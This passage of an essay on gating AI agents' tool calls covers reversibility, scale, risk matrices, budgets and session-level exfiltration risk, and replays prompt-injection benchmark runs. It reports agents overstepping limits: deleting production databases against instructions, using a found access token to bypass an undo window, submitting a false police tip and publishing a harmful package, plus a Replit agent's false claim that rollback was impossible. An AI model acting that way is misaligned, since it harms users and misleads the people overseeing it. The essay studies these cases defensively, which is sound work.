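| A colleague edits another paragraph | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Edit remains, colleague's work kept | Edit undone, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Edit undone, colleague's work lost | Edit remains, colleague's work kept | Edit remains, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the whole file always counts as a success under the planning-theory formula π(a(s)) = s, which assumes that nobody else does anything between the action and the undo. Returning to the starting state is the wrong goal whenever other people are also making changes. Research on impact measures found the same problem with the starting-state baseline, which gave an agent a reason to keep a customer from eating the sushi.

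A better goal might be the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. This is the inaction baseline, and a three-way merge comes close to it when the edits are in separate places. But if the agent had never created the table, the colleague would have had nowhere to put the row, so this goal also requires deleting the row. The colleague would be unlikely to consider that a successful recovery. Restoration therefore has to mean removing the unwanted effect while keeping legitimate later work. Sometimes no automatic procedure can do both, as when two people had changed the same line and the merge left the decision to a person.

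The draft labels class a commit as restorable, but it wasn't fully restorable during a merge. The database tests showed the opposite mistake with a tool that changes data with a query, which the labels class as irreversible. The tool makes each change permanent before it returns, so the database's rollback command can't undo it. But when the researchers saved the old value beforehand, they could easily write it back, even after a colleague had changed a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the researchers' conditional command did nothing and the newer value survived.

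### A closed tab

Closing a browser tab can destroy a half-written message, even though it deletes no files and sends nothing. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab, and tried to recover the text, either by reopening the address or with the browser's command for restoring a closed tab.

| Draft in the closed tab | Open the address again, any browser | Restore the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Restore the tab in Safari |
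|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Nothing returns | Full draft returns | Nothing returns |
| Plain text box, page saves every edit on the computer | Full draft returns | Full draft returns | Full draft returns |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | First edit returns | Full draft returns | First edit returns |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Nothing returns | Nothing returns | Nothing returns |

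The researchers operated Safari through its normal interface and controlled the other two browsers with software, so the difference may not be due to the browsers alone. For a gate, the cause matters less than the fact that results vary. The draft label for closing a tab, "hard to recover", overstates the difficulty for a page that saves every edit and understates it for the unsaved editor with formatting, where neither method recovered anything. To predict the result, a gate would need information on which browser the agent is using, how the page stores text, whether there is a draft, and how someone would try to recover it.

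### Three deleted databases

People and agents also misjudge what can be undone in practice. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, even though he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

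According to Lemkin, who published some of the agent's messages, the agent then told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin posted shortly afterwards that Replit was wrong and the rollback had worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Replit's own introductory guide described rollback as covering database changes (The Stack, 2025). A user who believed such a claim might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he now knows, he would have challenged it.

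The engineer Alexey Grigorev made the opposite mistake in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, describes how he asked Claude Code to clean up some duplicate cloud resources. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a stored record of what exists. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the agent had loaded an older record, which listed the live systems of his teaching platform. One `terraform destroy` command removed all of them, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

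Grigorev had counted on nightly backups to restore the database, but as far as he could see, the deletion had removed those too. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, so he could recover the database only with another company's help. He now has a program that turns each night's backup into a working database and runs a query on it to check that the backup works before he needs it.

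In a third case, whether a customer had time to undo a deletion depended on how the request was made. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. As Railway's Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. The agent instead used an access token it had found on the user's computer to send the request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the volume at once.

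Even Railway seems to have been unsure what it could recover. Earlier that month, a customer who had deleted the wrong volume in the same way asked for help in a forum thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS at first heard something similar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), but Railway restored its data within days, apparently in full. PocketOS's founder had complained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

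On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that deletions through the programming interface would now also be reversible for 48 hours. The command is still `volumeDelete` and its effect category is still "delete", but a customer who runs it by mistake can now undo it without asking anyone, if they notice within two days.

### Can the share of reversible actions be known in advance?

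Zhai and colleagues propose a number that sums up how recoverable a whole task is. Their reversibility ratio is

ρ(T) = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact undo) / all tools available for task T.

They describe the ratio as a structural property of the task, "known before execution begins". A planner could use it to decide in advance how closely to supervise an agent.

One method is meant to help an agent cope when a user changes the request partway through a task. When a new instruction arrives, the method finds the earliest step that conflicts with it and can't simply be reversed. It goes back to just before that step, undoes or compensates for what followed, and continues from there. In tests with the language model DeepSeek-V3, with 144 runs per method, it scored 3.07 out of 5 for the quality of the result. Starting again from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough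 to be due to chance. Starting again discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for this method.

These results show that accurate information about reversibility is valuable, but not that anyone has it in advance. The tools in the test were simulations, and the researchers assigned each one its class when they built it, so they knew the ratio from the start.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show how much the ratio can vary with real tools. Suppose a task requires four tools, which read a page, make a Git commit, create a database table and close a browser tab. If no merge is pending, nobody else uses the new table, and the draft in the tab comes back, all four actions are harmless or easy to undo, and the ratio is 1. If a merge is pending, a colleague adds a row to the table, and the tab held unsaved text in Safari, the ratio is 0.25, assuming the undo methods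 from the experiments are the only ones available. The same four tools can therefore produce both the lowest and highest ratios that Zhai and colleagues used in their tests.

The colleague adds the row after the agent has created the table. A gate could therefore have complete information about the database at the time of the call and still be unable to determine whether dropping the table later would be safe.

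The ratio also counts tools rather than uses. Zhai and colleagues conclude that, in a task of n steps, the expected number of actions with unavoidable recovery costs is at least (1 − ρ) × n. That would follow if the agent used all its tools equally often. An agent with one tool for reading invoices and one for paying them has a ratio of 0.5. If it reads 19 invoices and pays one, the formula predicts at least 10 such actions, but there is only one.

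Their advice to designers is sounder than the ratio. They point out that no planning method can unsend an email, so the way to make an agent's mistakes easier to recover from is to change its tools, for instance by adding ways to cancel actions or by leaving irreversible steps until last. Railway did this when it delayed deletions. In a workspace that keeps every version of every file, holds deletions for two days and blocks outgoing messages, an engineer could state in advance that nearly everything is recoverable. Deleted data would still be lost after two days, and someone would have to sort out by hand any later work that depends on the agent's mistake.

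## Scale: how much an effect changes

Two actions can be equally reversible but differ greatly in how much they change. An owner can restore one deleted file from a recycle bin in seconds. If an agent has emptied the folders of 200 colleagues, an administrator may still be able to restore every file, but the office could lose a day's work in the meantime.

### Four meanings of scale

Scale can mean the number of objects an action touches, such as files, records or servers. It can also mean the number of people affected, the value of what the action touches, or the total effect of many actions. The scale of a single action often depends on which of the first three measures is used.

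| Tool call | Objects touched | People affected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 4,000 cached thumbnails | 4,000 files | None | Minutes of computing time |
| Delete the only copy of a thesis | 1 file | 1 | Years of work |
| Email the wrong meeting time to a mailing list | 1 message | 3,000 | A few minutes each |
| Refund $2 to a customer who isn't owed it | 1 payment | 1 | $2 |

Deleting the thumbnails touches the most objects, but nobody would notice. The refund looks trivial, but an agent that made the same mistake 10,000 times would give away $20,000, and someone reviewing a single call would not see that total.

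### One file or thousands

The command `rm notes.tmp` deletes one file, while `rm *.tmp` deletes every file in the current folder whose name ends in ".tmp". The effect category is "delete" in both cases. The arguments show that the second command could delete more files, but the number depends on the folder, which might hold three matching files or thousands. A gate can count the matching files by listing them, which changes nothing. Similarly, how many people receive an email to a mailing list depends on who has subscribed.

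An agent can turn a small request into a large action by choosing a broad pattern. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match them, and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

People make similar mistakes. In February 2017, engineers were investigating a slow billing system for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an authorized team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a small number of servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed more than intended. Checking only the person's role and the type of command would not have caught the error.

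### Severity from 0 to 10

In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude Code tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of GPUs, the processors used for AI training, while they were still running jobs. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A category such as "stop a process" covers both killing processes across two thousand pods and stopping a single frozen process, which coding agents do routinely.

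The 0-to-10 severity scale, which a language model applied to Anthropic's recorded sessions, puts numbers on such differences. Anthropic described three points on it.

| Score | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Company-wide, irreversible harm | Leaking a company's entire source code |
| 7 | Production-level severity | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 0 | Fully reversible action confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |

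This scale can separate deletions that share a label, but it combines several properties in one number: how far the harm spreads, how important the affected system is, and whether anyone can reverse the damage. The example for 7 gives no row count, so it could describe the loss of one customer's record or a million. The two thousand pods are also hard to place on the scale. If the training jobs had saved their progress recently, the company would have lost some computing time, but otherwise it might have lost weeks of work.

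The ratings also give only the order of severity. A 10 is worse than a 7, but the descriptions don't show how much worse, so adding the ratings of several actions doesn't measure their combined impact. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) criticizes safety engineers for adding and multiplying such ratings. Anthropic used its scale more cautiously when it counted the sessions rated 7 or higher, since a cutoff requires only that the model rank the actions correctly.

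### What coarse risk ratings get wrong

Safety engineers often rate a hazard's likelihood and severity separately. A risk matrix is a grid that combines the two ratings into an overall level, such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

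A small grid shows why. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Each is rated low below 0.5 and high above it. The overall level is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise.

| Action | Likelihood | Severity | Level in the matrix | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | Low | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.2025 |
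| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Actions A and B have the same level, although B carries 81 times A's risk. Action C has a higher level than B but less than a third of B's risk.

The errors are worst when severe events are rare and minor ones are common. Cox considered hazards for which likelihood equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, every hazard the small grid rates as low has a risk between 0.125 and 0.141, and every hazard it rates as medium has a risk below 0.125. Someone who used the grid to pick the riskier of a low and a medium hazard would always be wrong, and would do better by tossing a coin. Agents may well produce a similar pattern, with many harmless edits and an occasional disaster.

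Better boundaries can't remove the problem completely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, while cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so some hazards always end up on the wrong side of an edge. Cox set three modest conditions, including that every hazard in the top level must be riskier than every hazard in the bottom one. Only one arrangement of a three-by-three grid with three levels satisfies them, and it gives the lowest level to the whole bottom row, where likelihood is lowest. If the rows cover equal ranges of likelihood, a 30% chance of the worst possible loss gets the same level as a 1% chance of a trivial one.

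*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the likelihood or severity by a fixed factor. These scales distinguish better among risks that range from tiny to enormous. But if each step is a factor of ten, two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of almost 100. People can also misread such scales. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants and found that matrices were not always clearer than a short text. Labels that grew with the quantities, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, helped people more than labels from 1 to 5.

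A grid's warnings also depend on how it defines severity. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, compare two weather forecasts. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and the second gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. A grid that requires at least a 10% chance in some category issues a warning only for the second forecast, although the first is more threatening because it implies a 27% chance of moderate weather or worse. Taggart and Wilke instead define the categories as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", which fixes the problem. A gate that estimates how many records a command might delete could likewise use categories such as "at least 100" and "at least 10,000".

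Defenders of risk matrices accept much of the mathematics but question how much it matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Likelihood and severity were strongly negatively correlated, as in Cox's worst case. The "low" level covered a thousandfold range of risk, but every infection rated medium was riskier than every one rated low. The researchers got a wrong ranking only after adding invented hazards that fitted the general trend. They recommend keeping the matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

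Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, adds that no tool can rank most hazards reliably, and that it hardly matters whether a serious risk is third or fourth on a list. In Talbot's view, most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix in isolation, without careful definitions or a comparison of costs and benefits. This is a reasonable defence of a matrix that managers discuss in a meeting, but it offers less support for an automated gate that allows every action rated "low", because the gate applies the rating without any discussion.

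### One expensive call in a thousand

Some categories look safe because nearly everything in them is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls of the same type. Of these, 999 cost $1 each in minor repairs, and one costs $100,000. The median loss is $1, but the mean is

(999 × $1 + 1 × $100,000) / 1,000 ≈ $101.

The single bad call accounts for 99% of the total loss.

An engineer who sets the policy from experience may never have seen that call. If one call in 1,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 100 calls has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and even a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance. The average loss in a sample with no disaster would be $1, and the category would seem harmless.

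If the reviewer notices the bad call, asking a person before every call prevents an average loss of $100 per call, which is worthwhile if each interruption costs $10. With a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, the benefit falls to about $14 per call, barely more than the interruption costs.

Asking only about unusually large calls is much cheaper. If the disastrous call is the only one that deletes more than 100 records, a gate with a limit of 100 interrupts someone just once, at a cost of $10. But this works only if the loss depends on the number of records. A limit of 100 files wouldn't stop a call that deletes a single file, even if that file is the only copy of a thesis.

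People may be able to limit the size of a disaster even when nobody can estimate its likelihood. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from its "blast radius", the damage it could do, which grows as agents gain access to more systems. Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders a user has shared with it. One setting lets the agent read and change files in a folder but not delete them. As with Codex's sandbox, the agent can still do damage inside the boundary, but the loss is limited to the contents of the shared folders unless the user also connects the agent to other services.

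### Many small permitted actions

A gate that reviews calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk because each spill is negligible, and the second is rated a high risk. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

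Ratings offer no way to correct this. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk management, which warns that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. To measure an accumulating effect, a gate has to count something that can be added up, such as dollars, records or messages, and it needs a history of earlier events. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which are evident from a single call, from cumulative ones, which a gate can recognize only by relating the call to earlier events.

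A rate limit restricts how many calls an agent can make in a given period. A budget restricts a total, such as the number of records deleted, and a spending cap is a budget for money. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) contrasts two rules for transferring credits. The first denies any transfer of more than 10 credits, so it would allow a hundred transfers of 10. The second adds each new transfer to the team's spending over the past 24 hours and denies the transfer if the total exceeds the team's limit.

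An approval can also include limits. In *AGATE* (2026), a security system for agents, a standing permission can specify a maximum amount per call, a maximum total, a number of uses and an expiry date. If the permission limits the amount and the system can't determine how much a call involves, the permission doesn't cover that call. Each permission has its own total, so an agent with several permissions could exceed the total for any one of them by combining them.

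Runaway spending is the best-documented kind of accumulation. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source agent projects in which agents used more of a paid service than their users intended. In a typical case, a call fails and the agent keeps retrying it, at a few cents per attempt. The most expensive confirmed case cost one user about $2,150. Because Khan searched for such failures, the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

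A spending cap stops a retry loop whatever its cause, but if the software adds up the cost only after each call, the last call can push spending over the cap. Khan's program instead reserves the estimated cost before each call and refuses the call if too little money remains. By default, this estimate is four to six times the actual cost, so the program temporarily ties up money that the agent won't spend.

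Several agents that share a budget can also exceed it together. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks show 1 credit left, so both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11. Khan reproduced this kind of failure with a carelessly written program, which exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. A counter that completed one check and deduction before starting the next stayed within the budget every time.

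The same problem can arise while a person considers a request, because other agents may spend the money before the person approves it. So the gate has to either check the budget again after approval or reserve the amount when it sends the request.

A budget limits only what it counts. A limit of 50 delete calls counts `rm *.tmp` once, whether it removes three files or thousands, and a spending cap doesn't limit unwanted emails. In auto mode, Claude Code limits blocked actions. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. This catches an agent that keeps trying to get around the gate, but not one whose small harmful actions all pass.

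Someone must also decide what happens when a budget runs out. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer networks, describes a budget's limit as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, ask for help or roll back its work. For a job dangerous to abandon halfway, such as moving a database, the budget should reserve enough to finish or undo the work.

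### Choosing the period

A gate that limits the number of changes can reach opposite decisions depending on the period over which it counts. Suppose one agent wrongly deletes 40 customer records every hour, while another deletes 1,200 expired records in ten minutes once a month, as its owner intended. An hourly limit could block only the intended deletions, while a monthly limit could block only the wrongful ones.

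| Limit on deletions | Faulty agent | Monthly clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 an hour | Allowed (40) | Blocked (1,200) |
| 1,000 a day | Allowed (960) | Blocked (1,200) |
| 5,000 in 30 days | Blocked on the sixth day | Allowed (1,200) |

The hourly and daily limits block the harmless job but let the faulty agent delete 28,800 records in 30 days. The monthly limit works correctly in both cases, but it would also let an agent delete 5,000 records in one minute. A company could apply all three limits and make an exception for the planned clean-up.

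When the count resets also matters. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate computer, counts each tool's calls in fixed periods. With a limit of 100 calls per clock hour, an agent could make 200 calls within a few minutes, 100 just before 11:00 and 100 just after. A rolling period, like the 24 hours in Peng and Wu's rule, prevents this because it always ends at the present moment.

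The right period for a limit depends on how long the effect lasts. An overloaded server may recover within minutes, so an hourly limit on requests makes sense. Deleted records stay deleted until someone restores them. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and someone reviews the deletions every Friday, a weekly limit caps the number of records that person might have to restore.

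## Downstream consequences: what follows after the call returns

When an agent changes a laptop's price in an online shop from $900 to $90, it edits one field in one record. The staff can restore the old price in seconds, so the edit is small and reversible. But if 40 customers order the laptop before anyone notices, the shop must give up $32,400 or cancel 40 orders. That loss depends on how many people see the price and how long it stays up, neither of which is in the record.

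A call can lead to harm after it returns. People may react to a message or a form, the change may trigger another program, or the effect may not occur until a later event. Information the agent gets from one call can also make its next call more dangerous.

### A tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had given the model the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of these pages was on a police site that collects information about open cases. The model filled in the site's form as if it were a witness and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot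 Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The site stored the tip, but the notification email went to spam and nobody passed the tip on to investigators. Anthropic came across it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October. They had not known about the tip until then, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic published its account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

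Anthropic had tried to prevent harm by forbidding certain categories of action: the model was never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false tip adds a record to a database and destroys nothing, so the model could send one without breaking the rule against destructive submissions, at least on a literal reading.

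MCP's destructive hint has the same gap as Anthropic's instruction, but EffectWorld's "destructive" type includes anything that reaches other people, so under it the agent would have needed someone's confirmation before submitting the form. But a rule that covers every form also covers search boxes, cookie notices and newsletter sign-ups. To single out the police form, a gate has to depend on who receives the text, what they normally do with it, and whether it is true.

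Anthropic fairly describes the cases in its report as having "minimal real-world impact", but the outcome of this case depended on a spam filter that neither the model nor Anthropic knew about. If the same call had produced an email that reached a detective, the police might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. A gate has to judge an action by the range of likely outcomes, so one lucky result is weak evidence that false tips are harmless.

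The delay also affects whether anyone can repair the damage. On the day of the submission, a phone call to the police would have been enough. A 48-hour undo period, like the one Railway now offers for deleted volumes, would have ended 70 days before Anthropic found the tip. For effects that reach strangers, how soon somebody notices can therefore matter more than whether a remedy exists.

### One change, several programs

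The police form had already set off a second program, which sent the notification email, and a third, which filed that email as spam. Business software often has longer chains. When an agent changes an order's status from "on hold" to "ready", for example, one program may charge the customer's card, another may print a shipping label, and a third may email the customer. The agent has edited only one field, but changing it back won't refund the card or recall the parcel.

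One deletion can also trigger others inside the same database. A designer can declare that deleting a customer also deletes the customer's orders, and that deleting an order deletes each line of it. If a customer has 40 orders with five lines each, a command that names one row deletes 241 rows. Many databases report only the row that the command named, so the result of the call understates what it did, and a gate with a limit of 100 deletions would count only one.

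Some of these connections are easy to find. The database keeps a list of its own deletion rules and triggers, which are instructions that run automatically when a table changes, and a gate can read the list without altering anything. But the list doesn't include a program that checks the table every minute for new orders, and that program's owner may work in another department or company. The list therefore gives only a minimum for what will follow, and engineers who know the system have to supply the rest.

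A backup doesn't help much with downstream consequences. Waghmare and Sufi let a gate treat an edit as restorable if the software has saved the earlier version and confirmed that the copy exists before the call runs. They exclude automation that the edit triggers, along with payments, access changes and disclosure, because a saved file can't reverse any of these. But the exclusion works only if somebody knows about the automation. Their classifier doesn't search for it, and their experiments didn't test it.

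### Effects that wait

Some actions have no effect until a later event. In another of Anthropic's tests, a security exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where programmers download ready-made code. According to Fortune (2026), the model reasoned at one point that the exercise was still a simulation. Android Authority reports that 15 systems downloaded and ran the package before it was removed.

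Someone who inspected the registry a second after the call would have found one new file and no damage. The harm came from 15 later installations, and removing the package prevented further ones without undoing those. The harm also depended on the environment, since the same call to a sealed copy of the registry would have harmed no one. Anthropic described the incident as a failure of containment because the model could reach the open internet during the test.

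With a waiting effect, the total harm grows until someone removes the cause. Suppose ten people a day install a faulty package. The same publication reaches ten systems if the publisher withdraws the package after one day, and 720 if nobody notices for 72 days, as with the police tip.

Other delayed effects may never do any harm. An agent that switches off nightly backups to free disk space causes no loss unless the disk fails or someone deletes the wrong table. Auto mode's rule against turning off logging deals with the same kind of change. An impact measure with inaction rollouts could register such a change if the simulated future included the chance of a failure. An engineer can also make a rough estimate by hand, without predicting whether or when the disk will fail. If the data is worth $50,000 and there is a 1% chance of needing the backup in any month, each month without backups costs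 $500 on average.

### Why risk belongs to a session

The effects described so far all begin with a change the agent makes. Reading can also have consequences, because what an agent has read affects what it can disclose later and whose instructions it might follow.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol build on an idea from the software developer Simon Willison, who named three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions that someone else has placed in a document. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because there is then no private data to steal, no outside content to influence the agent, or no way to send the data out.

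Nobody can rate a tool's risk by examining the tool alone. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's email, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and no server's author can know what the others provide. The maintainers conclude that the risk is "a property of the session", meaning the whole run of calls in which the agent keeps what it has learned.

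The order of the calls matters as well as the choice of tools. Suppose a session has three calls: read a private file, open an outside web page, and send a message.

| Order of the calls | What the agent has already read when it sends the message |
|---|---|
| Message, file, page | Nothing |
| File, message, page | Private data |
| Page, message, file | Untrusted content |
| File, page, message | Private data and untrusted content |

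An agent that reads private data, reads from an untrusted source and sends a message can make those three calls in six orders. All three conditions are present when the message is sent only if it comes last, as it does in two of the six. A gate that classifies calls by category gives the message the same label every time. To tell the cases apart, it needs to record whether the agent has already read private data in the session and whether it has read anything from an untrusted source.

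Several proposals would give software the information it needs to apply such a rule. One of the five open proposals for new MCP annotations covers trust and sensitivity. It comes from GitHub and OpenAI, which found the existing labels insufficient in their own products. Another idea is to label a tool's responses as well as the tool itself, since one search may return a company's own manual and the next a stranger's comment. A client could then require approval for outgoing messages once untrusted text arrives.

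A rule that applies only when all three conditions are present can miss some harms. An agent can send a customer list to the wrong address by mistake, which takes only private data and an outward channel. The rule can also miss harms that span sessions. If an agent copies private details into a notes file today and reads them in a new session tomorrow, a gate that resets each session may treat them as harmless text. To prevent this, the record of where the information came from would have to stay attached to the file.

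The rule can also become too broad. A coding agent usually reads private source code within its first few calls, and the session involves private data from then on. If the agent also consults the web, as many do, the gate will soon require confirmation for every outgoing message for the rest of the session. It then does little more than a fixed rule requiring confirmation before sending.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

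Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule of this kind on 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. They worked out where different gates would have paused each run for human input. In 949 runs, the benchmark's designers had planted instructions meant to mislead the agent. The other 1,209 were harmless.

Once the agent has read any data, the session gate requires approval for every call that could carry information out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. That list was empty in the replay. The comparison was a plain read/write rule, which allows reads and requires approval for writes.

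The planted instructions succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of these, the researchers could connect the success to a particular call and check whether a gate would have requested approval for it. An approval point is a recorded call for which the gate would have requested approval.

| Gate | Harmful actions covered, of 29 | Approval points in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
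| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session gate, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Ask before every web visit, whatever the session has read | 29 | 1,911 |

The session gate covered 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule and added nine approval points, an increase of about 0.5%. On these figures, it looks like a large gain in coverage for very few extra approvals.

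All 11 of the additional actions, however, involved retrieving something from the web. Opening a web page sends a request to whoever runs the site, so a web read can also disclose information. When the researchers treated web reads as ordinary reads, the session gate covered 18 actions, no more than the simpler rule.

The last row of the table suggests that remembering the session contributed little in this test. A fixed rule that requires approval before every web visit also covered all 29 actions, with only seven more approval points than the session gate. Most of the improvement came from putting web reads in a different category, which supports using categories, or at least choosing them with disclosure in mind.

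Approval requests may not stay this rare in other work either. Of the harmless runs, 1,112 were customer-service conversations, which give an agent little reason to browse. Under the same settings, a research agent that reads one internal report and then opens 30 web pages would trigger 30 approval requests. A company could reduce these by approving common sites in advance, but each approved site would then be a channel that the gate no longer checks.

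Perfect coverage of 29 actions also overstates the protection the gate would provide. If it would have missed all 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't trace to a call, its coverage would be 62% of the 47. Covering an action also means only that the gate would have asked someone to review it. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers would have stopped about four of the 29. The session gate would also have interrupted them often, at about 22% of all calls in the harmless runs.

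In one variant, the gate did not ask for approval before the agent added text to a file if it had already saved a private copy of that file. This removed one approval point from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs with planted instructions. In a simulation, the copies restored the files exactly, so those edits were reversible. But an unexpected edit can also be the first sign that an agent is following the wrong instructions, and a gate that checks only whether the file is recoverable will miss it.

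### Are distant consequences too uncertain?

There is a reasonable case for ignoring downstream consequences. A gate has to decide in seconds, and its predictions get less accurate with each further step. If it can predict each link in a chain with 80% accuracy, it will get all four links of a four-link chain right only 41% of the time. Language models are also poor at forecasting how side effects spread, judging by *GlobeBench*. And since nearly any action could lead to harm somehow, a gate that accounted for every possibility would ask about nearly every action.

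The argument is right about long chains, but a gate usually needs to establish only whether the expected loss is larger than the cost of asking, which doesn't require the accurate forecast that the argument assumes. Suppose a false tip that reaches a detective wastes $240 worth of police time, and an interruption costs $1. If the reviewer always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile whenever the tip has more than about a 0.4% chance of getting through. Nobody at Anthropic could have said whether that chance was 5% or 50%, but asking is worthwhile at either figure.

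Uncertainty matters when the plausible range spans the threshold. If an agent corrects a spelling mistake on a public page, someone might conceivably misread the new sentence and lose $240. The chance could be one in a hundred or one in ten million, and the gate can't narrow that range by reasoning further. The objection holds in this case, and the gate should let the correction through without trying to guess the probability.

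Many downstream effects can also be judged without predicting anyone's behaviour. The session rule checks whether the agent has read something private and whether the next call can send it out. It doesn't need to estimate whether anybody will try to steal data. Both checks rely on facts about the present, as do checks of a list of subscribers, a deletion rule in a database, or the heading on a police form. Calling these consequences distant is misleading, since the information about them is available before the call runs.

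### Where prediction should stop

A workable limit is to count consequences up to the ordinary response of the first person or system outside the operator's control. Within its own systems, a company can trace the effects of a change as far as its records go. Beyond that, it can predict what a recipient normally does. A police force investigates tips, a supplier ships what a customer orders, and programmers install packages from a registry. People use these channels to get such responses, which are almost as predictable as the behaviour of a program. What a detective does after a fruitless interview, or what a programmer builds with the package, is too uncertain to help with the decision.

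With this limit, the gate will miss some harm. A harmless-looking message can start a rumour that drives away a company's customers, and a gate that forecasts only as far as the first reader won't catch it. Extending the forecast by a step would catch a few such cases but also block many more harmless actions. It makes more sense to extend it only for recipients who can do serious damage by responding normally, such as a hospital ward that acts on a dosage or a bank that acts on a transfer order.

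Past that point, protection has to come from controls that work without a forecast. On data theft, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol argue that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox, not a label. Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This prevents false tips regardless of what the police would have done with them, but Anthropic can't test its models on live websites in the meantime.

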